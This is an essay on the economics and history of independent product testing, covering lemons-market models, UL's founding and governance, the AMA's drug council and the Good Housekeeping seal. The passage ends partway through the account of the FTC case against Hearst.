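# Third-party product testing: how independent testers gain trust and influence over manufacturers

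## What a third-party tester is and how it can move a manufacturer

A third-party product tester is an organisation that examines products it neither makes nor buys for its own use. Electrical safety laboratories, consumer magazines, crash-test programmes and, more recently, evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) systems all do this work. Few can order a manufacturer to do anything, but some have led manufacturers to redesign, withdraw or relabel their products. Economists have written a good deal about how that can happen.

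### Kinds of testing

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a set of definitions from two international standards bodies. In first-party testing the maker examines its own product, as when a factory checks its kettles before shipping them. Testing by an outside consultant whom the maker controls is still first-party. In second-party testing the examiner has an interest in using the product, like a hospital that tries out a batch of gloves before ordering more. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product.

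Under this definition, consumer advocacy organisations are second parties because they represent users. Economists use the term more loosely. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on published quality information, counts the American magazine Consumer Reports as a third party. This looser usage is more convenient for studying influence, since the magazine neither sells the products it tests nor chooses them for its own use.

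Certification is one of several forms of third-party work. A tester checks a product against fixed requirements and, if it passes, lets the maker use a certification mark on it. The Energy Star label on refrigerators is a familiar example; the US Environmental Protection Agency runs the programme and relies on independent certifiers. Later units may differ from the specimen that passed, so many schemes add follow-up inspection, with unannounced checks at the factory or shop that products still match it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes the arrangement for radio transmitters, where private certifiers must later obtain samples from the supplier or the marketplace and report to the regulator every year.

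In comparative testing, the tester publishes a score or ranking for each of several rival products, as Consumer Reports does with washing machines. There is no pass mark, and the makers need not apply or agree. In an audit, the auditor examines records and procedures. At a cannery, this might mean checking whether the food-safety rules meet an international standard and whether the staff follow them, which is only indirect evidence about the cans it sells. An official licence is a government's permission to trade at all, such as a barber's licence. Dranove and Jin note that licensing usually checks inputs such as training, not the quality of the result.

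Third-party testing is often unnecessary. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a manufacturer's own declaration is generally enough where a fault would do little harm, or where there are suitable penalties or ways to remove bad products from the market.

### Hidden quality

A tester is most useful for hidden qualities, which buyers cannot judge before purchase and sometimes cannot judge afterward. Fire safety is an example. A shopper can judge the length of an extension cord but not whether its insulation will melt under load, and after a fire the owner may never learn that the cord caused it.

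Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, uses second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can shut down a market (a "lemon" is a bad car). Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average. In the model, quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value such a car at 1.5 × p/2, or three quarters of the price. At prices above 2, average quality stays at 1 and buyers will pay only 1.5, so no car sells at any price.

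An example with extension cords uses simpler numbers. Suppose a safe cord costs $7 to make and is worth $10 to a buyer, an unsafe one costs $1 and is worth $2, and half the cords on sale are safe. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay the average value, $6. At that price, makers of safe cords lose $1 on each one and leave the market. Once buyers realise that only unsafe cords remain, they pay $2. The market has lost its more valuable trade, since a safe cord produces a gain of $3 and an unsafe one only $1.

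Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as remedies for this sort of failure. He did not list independent testers, but they can also help. If a laboratory tests cords for 50 cents each and lets only safe ones carry its mark, the safe maker's cost rises to $7.50, but buyers will pay up to $10 for a marked cord, so the market for safe cords comes back. Unmarked cords sell for $2. The mark also gives the unsafe maker a reason to change. Switching to safe cords would previously have added $6 to the cost of each cord and nothing to its price, but with the mark it adds $6.50 to the cost and as much as $8 to the price.

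The mark helps safe makers only if unsafe makers have trouble getting it. If unsafe makers can get it easily, they all will, because it costs 50 cents and lets them charge far more than $2. Half of the marked cords are then unsafe, so buyers again pay only $6, and safe makers, whose costs are now $7.50, leave the market as before. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe cords, safe makers can stay in business even if the test is imperfect, as long as the laboratory wrongly passes fewer than about 45 of every 100 unsafe cords.

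Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show in a model of certification that even an accurate test may not be worth its price. Suppose that four cords in five are already safe. Buyers will then pay $8.40 for an unmarked cord, and no safe maker is driven out. Each safe maker still profits by paying for the mark. But even if every unsafe maker then switches to safe cords, the market gains 40 cents a cord and spends 50 cents on testing. Counting the benefit to neighbours of fewer fires would change this result.

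TRUSTe, an organisation that certified websites' privacy practices for a fee, offered something close to the open-to-all mark. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, judged the trustworthiness of sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm on whose advisory board Edelman sat. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the resulting junk mail. It also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of those without it. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and in ten years it had revoked two certificates.

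TRUSTe (2006) had rejected an earlier version of the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that all the others had to change something before they got the seal. That is compatible with Edelman's numbers if the sites that applied were worse than average beforehand. A fairer criticism of TRUSTe is that its rules did not restrict spyware or heavy emailing, so the seal covered less than visitors probably assumed. A rival seal from BBBOnLine, which examined applicants more closely, did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287, though the sample is small and the programme later closed to new applicants. Edelman's condition for a useful mark is that trustworthy sellers receive it more often than untrustworthy ones do.

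### Why makers of bad products can stay silent

The unravelling argument, made by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, suggests that a sound voluntary test could be enough to get manufacturers to disclose how safe their products are. Suppose that cords come in five grades of safety and that each maker knows its grade and can prove it at no cost. The maker of the best cord publishes its grade. Buyers then know that any cord without a published grade is of the second-best grade at most, so the maker of the second-best cord publishes too, to avoid being mistaken for a maker of something worse. The same reasoning applies to each grade down the scale until only the maker of the worst cord has no reason to publish, and buyers can infer its grade from the fact that it hasn't.

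In practice, many manufacturers don't disclose their products' quality and still do quite well. Dranove and Jin recount that many producers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off the bottle until a US law required nutrition labels. The fattiest dressings then lost a significant share of their sales, so buyers had evidently not been assuming the worst about unlabelled bottles. Only about half of American health maintenance organisations (a type of health insurer) published their scores through the industry's quality assessor, and some went through the assessment and then told the assessor to withhold the results.

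The argument depends on many assumptions, and Dranove and Jin describe how they can fail. If proof costs money, only sellers above some threshold of quality will pay for it, and average ones will keep quiet. Some sellers don't know their own quality and may prefer not to find out. For example, a drug company that had to publish every study of side effects might run fewer of them. Even the makers of less harmful cigarettes had reason to keep quiet about long-term harm, because the news would have hurt demand for the whole industry. Hotz and Xiao (2006) add that even the maker of a good product may gain by staying silent, because better-informed buyers can set off a price war.

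Buyers are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about silence, at least until they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Comparative testing therefore has an advantage that doesn't depend on technical skill, because a magazine that buys its samples in a shop can publish results for makers who would have preferred to say nothing.

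### Four routes from a result to the maker

The most obvious way a tester can influence a manufacturer is by leading buyers to switch to a better product, but often few do. In one estimate that Dranove and Jin cite, published ratings led only 0.7% of retired US federal employees to change health plans. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person whose choice it changed, and $1.11 averaged over everybody. Ratings have more effect when they surprise people. When New York State published report cards on heart surgery, high-ranked hospitals did not generally gain a significant share of patients, but hospitals whose rank differed from what people already believed did see their share change. A score two standard deviations below expectations could cost a hospital $1.4 million a year in revenue.

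A gatekeeper, such as an insurer, a retailer or a regulator, can keep an untested product off the market, so it can put as much pressure on a manufacturer as a great many buyers. Many American insurers refuse to pay for treatment in hospitals without the industry's credential, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent laboratory tests of children's products. A toy maker therefore has to care about the laboratory's results even if no parent has heard of the laboratory.

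Courts and regulators can also use a finding, sometimes long after the product has gone on sale. An injured customer may offer a published test as evidence that a product was defective or that its maker had been warned. A regulator may turn what testers measure into a rule that binds every maker, including those that never sought a test. The United States required publication of cars' rollover risk under a 2000 law and began setting minimum rollover standards under a 2005 law. Dranove and Jin credit the publication with helping to bring about the standards.

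The last route is through the firm's own engineers and managers, who read the result and act on it. Los Angeles County began posting hygiene grades in restaurants in 1998, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Most of the drop came from better hygiene in restaurants and home kitchens, and little of it from diners moving to cleaner restaurants. Drinking water is a clearer case because households can seldom choose another supplier. After larger Massachusetts utilities had to mail reports on contaminants to their customers, their total violations fell by 30 to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57%. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the managers feared complaints, feared the regulator or were simply embarrassed.

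Firms that respond to a test sometimes attend only to what it measures. One study in Dranove and Jin's review found that when the US government began publishing scores for nursing homes, the published aspects of care hardly improved and the unpublished ones got worse. Another found that report cards gave hospitals a reason to avoid the sickest patients, a form of gaming that improves the score without improving care.

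### Grounds for belief, and who pays

A tester can use these routes only if people believe its results. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the value of a result depends on the tester's competence, impartiality and consistency. Competence is the easiest of these for an outsider to check, through accreditation, in which another body examines the laboratory. These checks have to end somewhere, and accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them, although they also assess one another. Some American motor vehicle departments check emissions inspectors more directly, by anonymously sending them cars to test.

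ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory with no ownership ties to a manufacturer may still not be impartial if it wants that manufacturer's business next year.

Publishing the method lets rivals and critics repeat the test and dispute it. Researchers at Score, a Stockholm research centre, point out that choosing which products to test, by what criteria and how to rank them takes judgement, so critics will usually find something to dispute. A tester is perhaps most persuasive when it has a record of unwelcome findings, such as failed products, withdrawn marks and bad scores for powerful firms, and two revocations in ten years is a poor record by that measure.

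Testing costs money, and a tester's incentives depend on who pays. Insurers have a direct interest in accurate results because they pay when a product burns down a house. Fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, the American safety tester. Manufacturers have the money and the specimens, but a tester they pay gets its income from firms it may have to fail. Charging buyers removes that pressure, but it is hard to raise enough revenue because people can learn the results without paying. A diner who sees the queue outside a well-reviewed restaurant, for example, doesn't need to buy the guidebook. Governments can fund tests from taxes and compel manufacturers to cooperate, though manufacturers may lobby the same officials. Donors can fund tests that no customer would pay for, but they can stop whenever their interests change.

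## Insurers, boiler inspectors and the Underwriters' label, 1860s to today

Some of the first influential third-party testers grew out of insurance for steam boilers, which often exploded in the nineteenth century. In April 1865, the boilers of the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* blew up and killed more than a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Corrosion and cracks inside a working boiler are hidden, so even the people who worked beside it every day could not judge its condition.

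An association of steam users in Manchester, England, began offering its members boiler inspections in the 1850s. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors examined a boiler before the company would insure it, and regularly while the policy ran. If they found a fault, the company could demand a repair or a lower working pressure, or refuse the policy. Hartford also drew up specifications for new boilers, and boiler makers whose customers wanted insurance had good reason to follow them.

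In Germany, boiler owners organised inspections themselves. After a brewery's boiler exploded in Mannheim in 1865, local owners set up an association whose engineers inspected members' boilers, and owners in other cities copied it. In the 1870s Prussia began to excuse association members from inspection by state officials, which gave owners another reason to join. The associations later began inspecting lifts, cars and electrical equipment, and in the twentieth century they became the *Technische Überwachungsvereine* (technical inspection associations), or TÜVs. Several are now international testing businesses that manufacturers pay. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, faced years of litigation over its approval of a French manufacturer of faulty breast implants.

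### Why an insurer has reason to inspect honestly

An insurer that inspects carelessly pays for its own mistakes. Suppose the annual premium on a boiler is $50 and an explosion would cost the insurer $10,000. If a sound boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in a year, the insurer can expect to pay out $10 a year on it. If a corroded boiler has a 1 in 10 chance, the expected payout is $1,000 a year. An inspector who passes the corroded boiler to keep a customer happy therefore saves the insurer a $50 premium at an expected cost of $1,000.

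This incentive extends only to losses the insurer pays for, so a company that insures buildings has less reason to worry about burned workers. An insurer that can raise everyone's premiums after a bad year also loses less from accidents than the example suggests.

With electrical goods, one model of switch might end up in thousands of buildings insured by dozens of companies, so an insurer that paid to test it would also be helping its competitors. It made more sense for fire insurers to share the cost of testing, which is how Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began.

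### From the Chicago fair to a laboratory

The World's Columbian Exposition, held in Chicago in 1893, had miles of electrical wiring close to walls of plaster and jute. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, the insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. The organisers responded with a stronger fire brigade and stricter inspections. The insurers also brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who worked as an inspector for insurers in Boston. The Boston insurers had already turned down his proposal for a system to test electrical equipment before it went on sale. In Chicago, Merrill inspected the wiring and exhibits, and the insurers there agreed to cover the fair at least partly because of that work.

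UL Research Institutes' *Our History* notes that the fair ran without a major electrical fire. It did have other fires, including one in the Cold Storage Building that killed twelve firemen. Investigators blamed the design of the building's smokestack.

Merrill then set up a laboratory above a Chicago fire patrol station, with the backing of two regional insurers' organisations and $350 worth of equipment. Its first report, dated 24 March 1894, concerned an asbestos paper whose maker claimed that it was fireproof and did not absorb water. Merrill found that it was fireproof but absorbed water and could not serve as electrical insulation. In 1895 the laboratory completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. It incorporated as Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, put about $300,000 into it.

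An early report on automatic sprinklers gave Merrill the first sign that his work could influence manufacturers. He and a colleague sat up at night checking the report page by page because they expected experts in the East to attack it. Instead, some of the makers they had criticised came to see them and began making the improvements the report indicated. The makers had a strong commercial reason to improve their products, since insurers were the report's main readers and a sprinkler is much easier to sell if it lowers the building's premium.

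### How a product won the label

By the 1910s UL had a settled procedure. The maker applied, described the product and agreed to pay for the test whatever the result. UL then said what sizes it wanted and how many specimens, usually one of a large device but sometimes many of a small one. If a machine was too big to ship, engineers went to the factory at the maker's expense.

The engineers tested the specimens for the hazards they might meet or cause in use. To earn a label, one safe spent an hour in a gas furnace and then fell 30 feet onto a pile of bricks, and the engineers tested it again the next day. They increasingly worked from written standards. The first, published in 1903, covered tin-clad fire doors and shutters. With a written standard, makers knew in advance what they had to achieve, and engineers had less room to favour one maker over another. Tests took between ten days and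 six months, and the average in 1916 was a month.

In a 1914 address reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), Merrill explained that UL's council had to approve the engineers' reports before UL issued them. The council had 22 members with long experience in the field, including the director of the US Bureau of Standards. Merrill thought that people who had seen products in service would draw better conclusions from laboratory data than the engineers could alone. A council of outsiders also made it harder for an engineer to do a client a favour, although Merrill did not give that as a reason.

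About half of the products failed UL's tests, and UL told only the maker, who could change the design and pay for another test. Electric irons were on sale by 1912 and often started fires when people left them switched on. UL did not list one until 1926, when it passed a model that controlled its own temperature, according to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc.* (updated 2018). Later failures led to smaller changes. In the 1960s a radio's base cracked open enough in an impact test for a finger to reach a live part. The maker reinforced the base, and some months later the UL engineer on the project found the reinforced model on sale in a Sears shop.

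If the product passed, UL added it to the lists it sent to insurers and inspectors. From about 1905 it also offered a label for the product itself, with follow-up inspection at the factory. Merrill told the 1914 audience that these checks also kept competition from forcing makers to lower the quality of their goods.

By 1914 inspectors were visiting about 1,000 factories, daily where necessary, and labelling the goods that matched the approved sample. Makers used 40 million labels in a year. Inspectors tested every section of fire hose, but UL re-examined some appliances only once a year. In certain industries UL also collected goods that had been in use for months or years, retested them and compared the makers' records every month. These retests were especially valuable because only they could show whether the original test had predicted how the goods would perform in use.

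### How the label became hard to avoid

No general law required manufacturers to submit products to UL. One of its officials told a group of political scientists in 1928 that its findings had no legal authority. But by then several gatekeepers already relied on them.

Insurers received UL's lists, and a property owner who installed listed equipment could hope for a lower premium. The people who decided whether a building's wiring was acceptable also had close ties to UL. The National Fire Protection Association, a body of fire experts, drew up the National Electrical Code, which cities could adopt as law. Two of UL's early presidents headed the committee responsible for the code, and many of UL's local representatives worked for insurers' inspection and rating bureaus. City inspectors with hundreds of buildings to visit could also look for a label far more quickly than they could judge each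 fitting themselves.

UL opened a San Francisco office in 1923, and within a few years Los Angeles and Portland required every electrical product sold there to have a UL listing. Manufacturers were unlikely to build a separate model for two cities, so these rules could affect what they sold elsewhere.

Retailers had the same effect without any ordinance. In *Setting Safety Standards*, a study of public and private safety rules, Cheit (1990) reports that J. C. Penney and other large retailers wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders. People in the trade told Cheit that nobody could market an electric appliance in the United States without a UL listing. Cheit concludes that many "voluntary" standards were coercive.

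UL used this pressure in its own sales material. In a pamphlet quoted in the United States Board of Tax Appeals' *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1942), it told manufacturers that most American underwriters and many public authorities accepted or required its listing. But the pressure was uneven. When UL's president toured the country in 1959 to meet city building inspectors, surprisingly few had heard of its listings for building materials.

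### What the label did not cover

The label covered the risk of fire, electric shock and injury, so a labelled toaster could still toast badly or wear out in a year. Safety and performance overlapped only for products such as fire extinguishers, which put people in danger if they fail to work.

Even within safety, the label covered only the hazards that UL had thought to test for. Asbestos did well in fire tests, and the authorised history acknowledges that UL and other fire experts helped to make it popular in houses and schools. It later proved deadly to people who inhaled its fibres. Merrill's 1894 finding that asbestos paper would not burn was correct, but it did not show whether the material was safe to live with. Fire insurers had little reason to investigate this, because fire policies do not cover lung disease.

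A label also could not guarantee that people would use the product as the laboratory had. When a town tested its first UL-labelled fire hose, a length burst at low pressure and officials complained. A UL agent found scorched cotton around the break and asked the fire chief to repeat the test. The hose had been lying across rough fence timbers, and the friction made it smoke as water pulsed through it. Underwriters Laboratories tells this story to vindicate the label, and the agent's explanation is convincing. But fire crews do drag hoses over fences, and a town might reasonably expect a tested hose to survive that.

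### The makers paid and the insurers governed

UL began with insurers' money but soon became a maker-pays tester, funded by fees from the firms that wanted its approval. In a 1912 speech reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011), the National Board's president said that the Board provided the buildings rent-free and makers paid their share of running costs. The insurers' direct support ended around 1917.

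The best independent evidence on how this worked comes from a tax dispute in which UL claimed to be a charitable, scientific or educational body that owed no income tax. The Board of Tax Appeals therefore examined its accounts and constitution. In 1937 manufacturers paid UL $1.82 million, and its only other income was about $15,000 from investments. But insurers still governed it. Of its 15 trustees, 13 were officers of fire insurance companies, and the National Board cast 198 votes at members' meetings while each of the other 16 voting members cast one.

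This split between payment and control probably did more than anything else to keep UL strict. A maker could threaten to take its business elsewhere, but the people in charge of UL would have to pay for the fires if it passed a dangerous product. Losing one maker would also have hurt UL little, because it had about 3,000 under contract and the average one supplied roughly $600 a year, or about 0.03% of its income. A maker that left would lose the mark that its customers' insurers and inspectors looked for. Makers owed the test fee whether or not their product passed, so UL earned nothing extra from the test itself by passing one.

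UL earned more from products that passed, because it charged for their labels and factory inspections as well as for the test. Given that incentive, the failure rate of about one half is reassuring. But the number comes from UL, and makers could revise a failed product and resubmit it, so the rate does not show how many dangerous products eventually passed.

UL lost its tax case in 1943, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* that UL had been set up for business advantage and that any benefit to the public was incidental. The judges called its work "science for the sake of business". One member of the tax board had dissented the year before, arguing that UL did the public a tremendous service. Both views can be true, since insurers can save lives in the course of saving money. Neither the board nor the court ruled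 on whether the tests were accurate, and in 1954 Congress changed the tax code to give UL its exemption.

The appeal judges did notice a serious weakness in the arrangement. UL did not disclose publicly when a product failed, and buyers could rarely have a product tested because UL worked almost entirely for manufacturers. A shopper could not tell whether an unlabelled iron had failed or its maker had never applied. Secrecy probably made manufacturers more willing to submit products, but it also left dangerous ones on sale wherever no gatekeeper insisted on the label.

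### Critics and failures

UL's first critics were manufacturers who thought it was too powerful. Makers of rubber-covered wire argued with it for five years before accepting its standards. In December 1911 the Gutta Percha and Rubber Manufacturing Company, which made fire hose, sued the National Board, alleging that it was a monopoly in restraint of trade and had damaged the company's business. The complaint had some merit, because competing insurers had jointly set up a body whose refusal could shut a product out of much of the market, and manufacturers had few alternatives.

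In 1917 Merrill asked the National Board to stop describing UL as "under the direction of" the Board and to say instead that the Board had established it. He warned in letters that even the opening of an antitrust case could cost UL millions of dollars in goodwill. UL's move towards independence from insurers therefore came partly from a fear of lawsuits.

By the 1960s the main complaint was that private testing was too weak. The National Commission on Product Safety held hearings from 1968 to 1970. According to *Governing Safety*, a historian's summary of research on the transcripts, UL and several trade associations defended self-regulation, while the commissioners and many witnesses doubted that it could prevent enough injuries. At a Senate hearing, Senator Moss cited the commission's estimate that incidents connected with consumer products injured 20 million Americans a year and killed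 30,000. Those figures cover every kind of product, including many that UL never tested, so they are little help in judging UL's share of the problem.

UL changed its rules while the commission was at work. It opened its membership to consumer representatives, government bodies and safety experts, and limited any single interest to a third of the seats on its board. It also raised follow-up factory inspections from one a year to four. That suggests the earlier checks on some products had been rather weak, since a maker that expects one visit a year has plenty of time to cut corners.

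Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, but the agency relied on private testers. It chose UL to draft a compulsory safety standard for television sets. After 7,000 hours of engineering work, UL concluded that none was needed. UL may have been right, but it was hardly neutral, because a federal standard would have competed with its own.

One of the worst known failures involved circuit breakers, which are supposed to cut off the current before an overloaded wire catches fire. In 1980 Reliance Electric, which had recently bought the manufacturer Federal Pacific Electric, disclosed that Federal Pacific had used deceptive practices to obtain UL listings for many of its breakers. Millions were already in American homes. UL's engineers had not been lenient, but neither the original tests nor the follow-up inspections had uncovered the deception in time.

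Political scientists worried more generally that private bodies would weaken their standards to keep manufacturers' support. Cheit tested this by comparing four pairs of public and private safety standards. The public ones were usually stricter, as critics expected, but the private ones were sometimes surprisingly strict. Cheit also found that private bodies tended to act earlier and keep revising their standards, while government agencies often waited for a disaster, wrote one rule and left it unchanged. UL had more than 500 standards in force, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted about a dozen.

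It is still hard to say how many fires UL prevented. Its authorised history credits it with preventing untold thousands of injuries and deaths, and great city fires had become rare by the 1940s. But building codes, sprinklers and fire brigades improved over the same decades, and UL contributed to some of those improvements. Cheit found in 1990 that the only published work on UL was a handful of articles, mostly by UL's own staff.

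### Competing laboratories and a company with shareholders

For most of the twentieth century a maker of electrical goods had little choice of laboratory. The rules of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) named UL and Factory Mutual, another tester with roots in insurance, as acceptable testers of certain equipment. In 1988 OSHA began letting any laboratory apply to become a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" if it had the skills and equipment, inspected factories and was independent of the makers. MET Laboratories, a smaller firm that had gone to court over the old arrangement, was the first newcomer to win recognition. Around twenty laboratories now have it.

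Competition let makers take their business away from a tester they disliked. According to UL's authorised history, parts of its workforce had become insulated and averse to customer service, and its customers were the makers. Faster and more polite service does not harm safety, but a maker that can choose between laboratories may also prefer the one that interprets a doubtful result generously. Two things limit this: rival laboratories often test against standards that UL wrote, and OSHA inspects laboratories before it recognises them.

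UL had also come to rely more on makers' own testing. OSHA's *Underwriters Laboratories Incorporated* (1995), a notice on the renewal of UL's recognition, describes several such programmes. In the most widely used one, UL first checked a maker's laboratory and staff and then accepted the maker's test data. It repeated some of the tests at unpredictable times and reviewed the maker's competence at least once a year. In another programme, an experienced maker could swap in an equivalent switch or motor, keep using the mark and send UL the paperwork for review. OSHA found these programmes acceptable. They avoid much duplicated work but depend on the maker's honesty between checks, which had failed badly at Federal Pacific.

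In 2012 UL moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit company owned by the non-profit. That company, now called UL Solutions, listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. Its non-profit parent, UL Standards & Engagement, sold the shares but kept voting control. UL Solutions sells testing to manufacturers and has recently begun to certify AI products as well. The parent writes the standards, and a third organisation, UL Research Institutes, does safety research.

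The stock market listing of UL Solutions was a smaller change than it might seem. In 1937, when UL was officially a non-profit, it made a net profit of about 10% of its revenue, and manufacturers had been its main source of income for two decades. The listing added outside shareholders who gain when UL Solutions sells more certification. The parent organization, which writes the standards, gains too, so it now has a large financial stake in the company that tests products against them.

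An earlier change may have mattered more. Fire insurers once held nearly every seat on UL's board, but they lost their majority in the reforms of the late 1960s, so the people who would have to pay for UL's mistakes no longer controlled it. The risk of losing OSHA's recognition or the trust of inspectors and retailers now restrains the company. Shareholders have reason to protect that trust, because the mark is worth little without it. But a lenient decision brings in fees this year, and the damage to the mark's reputation may not appear until the products have been in people's homes for a decade.

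## Physicians, magazines and consumer unions, 1900 to 1970

Underwriters Laboratories could influence manufacturers because insurers and city inspectors looked for its label. Some other early testers published journals or magazines, and influenced manufacturers by refusing to advertise products they had not approved. They needed no law to do this, but they earned much of their income from the makers they approved. In the 1930s a group of American testers tried to avoid that problem by taking no advertising.

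### Doctors and drug advertisements

In 1900 American doctors prescribed many ready-made medicines without knowing what was in them, because makers often kept their formulas secret. A patient's recovery did not prove the medicine worked, since the patient might have recovered anyway. Medical journals printed the makers' claims and relied on the makers' advertisements for income.

The American Medical Association (AMA) created a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905 to examine drugs. Its 15 members included university scientists; Harvey Wiley, chief chemist of the US Department of Agriculture; and George Simmons, editor of the AMA's journal, JAMA. Simmons (1905) explained in *Letter from Chicago* that the Council was technically a committee to advise on JAMA's advertising pages. But it would also judge drugs whose makers had not asked to advertise, and list the drugs it accepted in a reference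 book for doctors.

One of the Council's first reports concerned headache remedies that their makers presented as new synthetic compounds. Several were mixtures of ordinary ingredients with acetanilide, a cheap and sometimes poisonous painkiller. A doctor could not have discovered this without a laboratory, and the AMA soon set one up for the Council.

Manufacturers paid nothing for the examination, which the AMA funded through its publications, chiefly JAMA. Morris Fishbein, who succeeded Simmons as editor in 1924, insisted in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* that no manufacturer could contribute a cent.

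JAMA could not shut a drug out of the market on its own, so the AMA asked other medical journals to refuse advertisements for drugs the Council had not approved. Journals run by state medical societies were the most likely to agree. Michigan's journal adopted a rule against advertising drugs the Council had disapproved, although an anonymous critic in *Inconsistency, Thou Art—A State Medical Journal* (1907) accused it of still taking money from proprietary medicines. The AMA later ran a bureau that sold advertising space for many state journals under the Council's rules. Drug firms that wanted doctors' respect did not advertise to the public, so if these journals turned them away, they had to rely on independent journals, letters to doctors and travelling salesmen.

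The independent journals, which had money at stake, objected loudly. One writer in *Proprietary Pharmacists and State Medical Association Journals* (1905) called JAMA the "Chicago Octopus" and complained that Simmons's rules would exclude Listerine and many other products whose makers paid promptly. *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908) predicted that few journals would obey the AMA's request.

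*Look for the Union Label* (1907) made a better argument. When the AMA founded the Council, it had said that a drug's absence from the list should not count against it, yet a California medical journal was now telling doctors to be suspicious of any unlisted drug. This was unfair to a maker with a good drug and an honest objection to the rules, but it was also probably what made the Council effective. Makers of bad products can usually stay silent because buyers don't assume the worst, but the medical journals were teaching doctors to do so.

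### Why the AMA gave up its seal

By the 1930s, makers of accepted products could display the Council's Seal of Acceptance, and the AMA was growing more dependent on those makers' money. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, an exhibition of old journal advertisements, traces this change to Fishbein's editorship, when drug advertising paid for a growing share of the AMA's operating expenses. A separate AMA committee on foods required makers of infant formula to advertise only to the medical profession, and formula became one of the most advertised products in JAMA. Until 1954, JAMA also carried cigarette advertisements, some of which claimed reduced health risks.

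A maker paid nothing for the Council's examination, but the AMA could sell it advertising only if the Council approved its product. The Council's members did not personally profit from this, and for decades they rejected products whose makers would gladly have paid for space. But the AMA, which employed the Council's staff, had a reason to want more approvals.

The AMA stopped awarding the seal in 1955. The Council continued to publish opinions on drugs, but makers no longer needed its approval to advertise in JAMA. Workload was probably part of the reason, because new drugs were arriving much faster than before the war and the Council judged them one at a time. Money was another likely reason, because the Council's rules kept some advertising revenue away from the AMA. *Administered Prices*, a 1961 report by Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee, cites a trade magazine's estimate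 that spending on drug advertising in medical journals and by direct mail rose by 219% between 1953 and 1958.

By 1963 the AMA was earning $10.1 million a year from advertisements in its journals, according to Ruge's *Regulation of Prescription Drug Advertising*. Critics concluded that it had given up its standards for money. Its income would probably have grown even if it had kept its seal, since drug advertising was rising everywhere, but dropping the seal removed an obstacle to that growth.

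No public agency was ready to take over. Until 1962 the Food and Drug Administration had no authority over journal advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did, but Ruge explains that the law largely exempted advertisements addressed only to doctors, on the theory that doctors had the expertise to evaluate them. Yet the AMA had created the Council half a century earlier because doctors could not evaluate such advertisements themselves.

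### The Good Housekeeping seal

Good Housekeeping, an American magazine about running a home, opened an Experiment Station in 1900 and was testing household goods by 1902. It later renamed the station the Good Housekeeping Institute. Makers paid a fee for each test, according to *The Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval* (Strach and Russell, 2003). The magazine soon refused advertisements for products that had not passed, and it promised readers their money back if an advertised product was unsatisfactory.

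The seal itself dates from 1909 and required a more rigorous test. A maker that earned it could print it on packaging without buying an advertisement. At first the magazine showed the seal only beside the Institute's reports, not in its advertising pages.

In the Institute's first year, the magazine reportedly turned away $196,000 of the $240,000 in advertising it was offered, but the figure comes from a 1940 trade-press article, published when the magazine was defending its honesty in a federal case. Its hiring of Wiley in 1912 is better evidence of serious intent. Wiley, who had left the government and was famous for campaigning against adulterated food, took the job for less money than other employers offered and stayed for 17 years.

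By the 1930s Good Housekeeping was Hearst's most prosperous magazine, and Time's *Embarrassed Housekeeper* attributed its wealth to the advertising that its seals and guarantee brought in. In August 1939 the FTC, which had just gained new powers over deceptive advertising, filed a complaint against Hearst. The FTC alleged that the magazine's seals and guarantees misled readers and that its advertising pages carried grossly exaggerated claims, including that a medicine would destroy the "pimple germ" in sixty seconds and that a cosmetic would refine pores until they were invisible. The magazine had also offered a "free" shopping service while collecting a commission of at least 5% on what readers bought.

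Hearst fought the case for 21 months. According to Time's *Tested & Not Approved*, each side called more than 100 witnesses, and a Polish ham advertised in Hearst's magazine burst open at one hearing and smelled so bad that officials had to clear the room. Some of the FTC's leading witnesses came from rival magazines, which had their own reasons to dislike the seal. Strach and Russell note that those rivals had advertised some of the same products.

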